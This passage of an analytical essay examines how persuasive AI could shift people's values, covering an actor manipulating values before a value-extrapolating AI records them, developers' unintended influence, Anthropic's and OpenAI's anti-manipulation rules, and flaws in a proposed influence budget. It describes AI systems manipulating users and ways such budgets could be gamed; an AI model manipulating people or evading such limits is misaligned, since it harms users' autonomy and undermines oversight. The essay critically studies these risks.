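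None of these experiments shows that AI gave anyone a lasting value that they held for its own sake. But the conversations lasted minutes, and the participants were adults. The German children who were still unusually antisemitic fifty years later had spent years in school and the Hitler Youth. It would be fairer to compare them with children who talk to the same AI tutor every day from the age of six, and we can learn very little about such children from these experiments.

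### Changing people before an AI acts on their values

The fading of induced value changes protects people only if someone keeps asking them what they want. Suppose an AI will record everyone's values on a particular day, extrapolate from them, and act on the result for decades. An actor who wants to influence that AI needs the change in people's values to last only until they are recorded. Even the brief shift towards self-enhancement could matter if the AI questioned people right after a conversation.

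The benefit would also be much larger. Kunievsky doesn't discuss such an AI, but his last-period rule shows how the incentive would grow. If $k$ is 25, raising support from zero to one half costs 6.25. No elite would pay that for one year of a policy worth 1 a year. If one decision settled the policy for ten years, the benefit would be 10, and the elite would pay to raise support to one half from any lower starting point. Its rivals could make the same calculation, so each would have a reason to start early.

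A weaker version of this motive already exists, since anyone who changes what people like in a model's answers can affect the next model trained on their ratings. But developers can collect new ratings for the model after that. An AI that no longer took in new information about people's preferences would be much harder to correct.

Coherent extrapolated volition wouldn't accept the recorded values unchanged. Its first condition, that people know more, would probably undo much of the opinion change produced in the persuasion experiments. Opinions that depended on false claims should disappear, and so should many that depended on hearing only one side. Thinking faster would also help, because someone who couldn't weigh 37 claims in 15 minutes could then do so.

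An actor who understood the procedure would therefore try to change people's ideals, which extrapolation could strengthen, instead of telling lies that it could expose. For example, a ministry could teach people to admire those who never pity an enemy. That lesson would contain no factual error for better information to correct.

Growing up farther together offers people some protection from what a single government teaches them, but a company whose assistant is popular in every country could influence both Ilse and the neighbours who might have changed her mind.

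The actor may only need to make objectors care less, rather than win them over, because under Yudkowsky's rules strong objections can stop the AI from acting. Suppose Ilse's government wants the neighbours' ports. Instead of persuading the neighbours to welcome annexation, it could spend years persuading them that ports aren't worth a quarrel. They would still prefer to keep the ports, but their extrapolated wishes might no longer be strong enough to stop the AI.

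Designers could remove some of the incentive by using people's values from a date that has already passed, since nobody can change those now. This would do nothing about older influence, such as Ilse's schooling. It would also leave out anything people had learned since that date, unless the extrapolation predicted it.

### AI developers as powerful actors

AI developers are better placed than most ministries to shape values on a large scale. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that equal access to persuasive AI wouldn't remove this advantage. If both sides of a dispute use the same model, its supplier can favour one of them by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

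A developer can also influence people without meaning to. In the study of value priorities, models from three companies shifted people's values in much the same direction, although nobody had instructed the models to do this. That isn't installation, but like the ranking of pupils in schools, it could become installation if the effect lasted and a company left its assistant unchanged because ambitious workers paid for more of its services.

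Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules against manipulation. In the constitution it released in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason, and to appeal to their emotions or interests only when this is accurate and relevant. The constitution adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does for their users but may not turn it against those users.

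The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put more emphasis on whose purpose the influence serves. A model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation, by hiding relevant facts or by selective emphasis. OpenAI also rules out using its models for large-scale manipulation. It allows general political persuasion, but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group.

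If Ruth's assistant made her homesick with carefully chosen reminders, Anthropic's rule would be easier to apply, because the method is objectionable even if the assistant has no agenda. OpenAI's rule more directly covers an assistant that uses only true statements but picks them to serve its own purpose. Neither rule clearly forbids making a one-sided case with a great many claims at a user's request, the method that worked best in the experiments. In the 2026 study, models from both companies argued for the positions they were given. False claims would break both companies' honesty rules, but a model may make them without intending to mislead.

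The rules also apply less to the companies' own choices. A company decides how a model behaves by default, what it refuses and how to measure its success, and any of these decisions could affect millions of people even if no conversation contains a manipulative sentence. The company can also rewrite its rules, and a government that finds them inconvenient can use an openly available model instead.

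### Limiting how far an AI may move someone

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose a limit on the total change an AI causes, whatever method it uses. Their paper, *Constructive Alignment*, builds on Carroll and colleagues' model of people whose preferences change. It compares a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy, $\pi$, with those she would have under a baseline policy, $\pi_0$. The AI's influence at time $t$ is the distance between them:

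$$\Delta_\theta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

This distance must never exceed a maximum, $\delta_{\max}$, and its sum over the whole period must stay within a budget, $B$.

Suppose we could measure Ruth's ambition on a scale from 0 to 10, and that with an ordinary calendar it would stay at 5 all year. An assistant that praises her late nights raises it to 6 in January and keeps it there. The distance between the two levels is 1 each month, which adds up to 12 over the year. If the maximum distance in any month is 2 and the budget for the year is 10, the assistant has stayed within the maximum but exceeded the budget.

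A limit like this has an advantage over asking people whether they approve, because it would count the change in Ruth even if she is delighted with her new ambition, as Beth was with hers. Kanwal and Tran separately require that people endorse how things went, judged by the preferences they have at the end. An AI could meet that condition by installing approval along with the preference, so the limit on influence has to provide most of the protection against manipulation.

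Kanwal and Tran intend the formula's maximum to restrict how fast preferences change, but it restricts only how far they are from the baseline at any moment. Ruth's assistant could raise her ambition by the full 2 points in one day and hold it there for five months without breaking either limit. The formula also compares averages, so an assistant equally likely to make her much more or much less ambitious would seem to have no influence on her.

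Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave much of the proposal unfinished. They don't specify how to divide preferences into layers such as passing wants and lasting values, how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, or how large the limits should be. They also leave the baseline open, suggesting it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education.

The choice of baseline matters most for people who have already been manipulated. Without an assistant, Ilse would go on believing what the ministry taught her. If that is the baseline, an assistant would use up its budget by helping her reconsider, but would use none by leaving her contempt alone. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination, addiction or violence. But to choose a different baseline for such cases,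 designers have to decide which preferences are harmful, and a government could ask them to include its opponents' preferences.

Their condition on factual beliefs would be easier to defend. It requires that an AI not increase people's errors about the facts that shape their preferences. This would rule out persuading Ilse with invented border raids, as well as careless falsehoods that no developer intended. It applies to factual mistakes, not moral disagreement, so it wouldn't stop an AI from teaching her to admire people who feel no pity.

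Someone would also have to add up the influence of different systems. Ilse might use one assistant at work, another on her phone and a third to help her daughter with history homework. If the government influenced all three, each could stay within its own influence budget while together they shifted Ilse's values three times as far.
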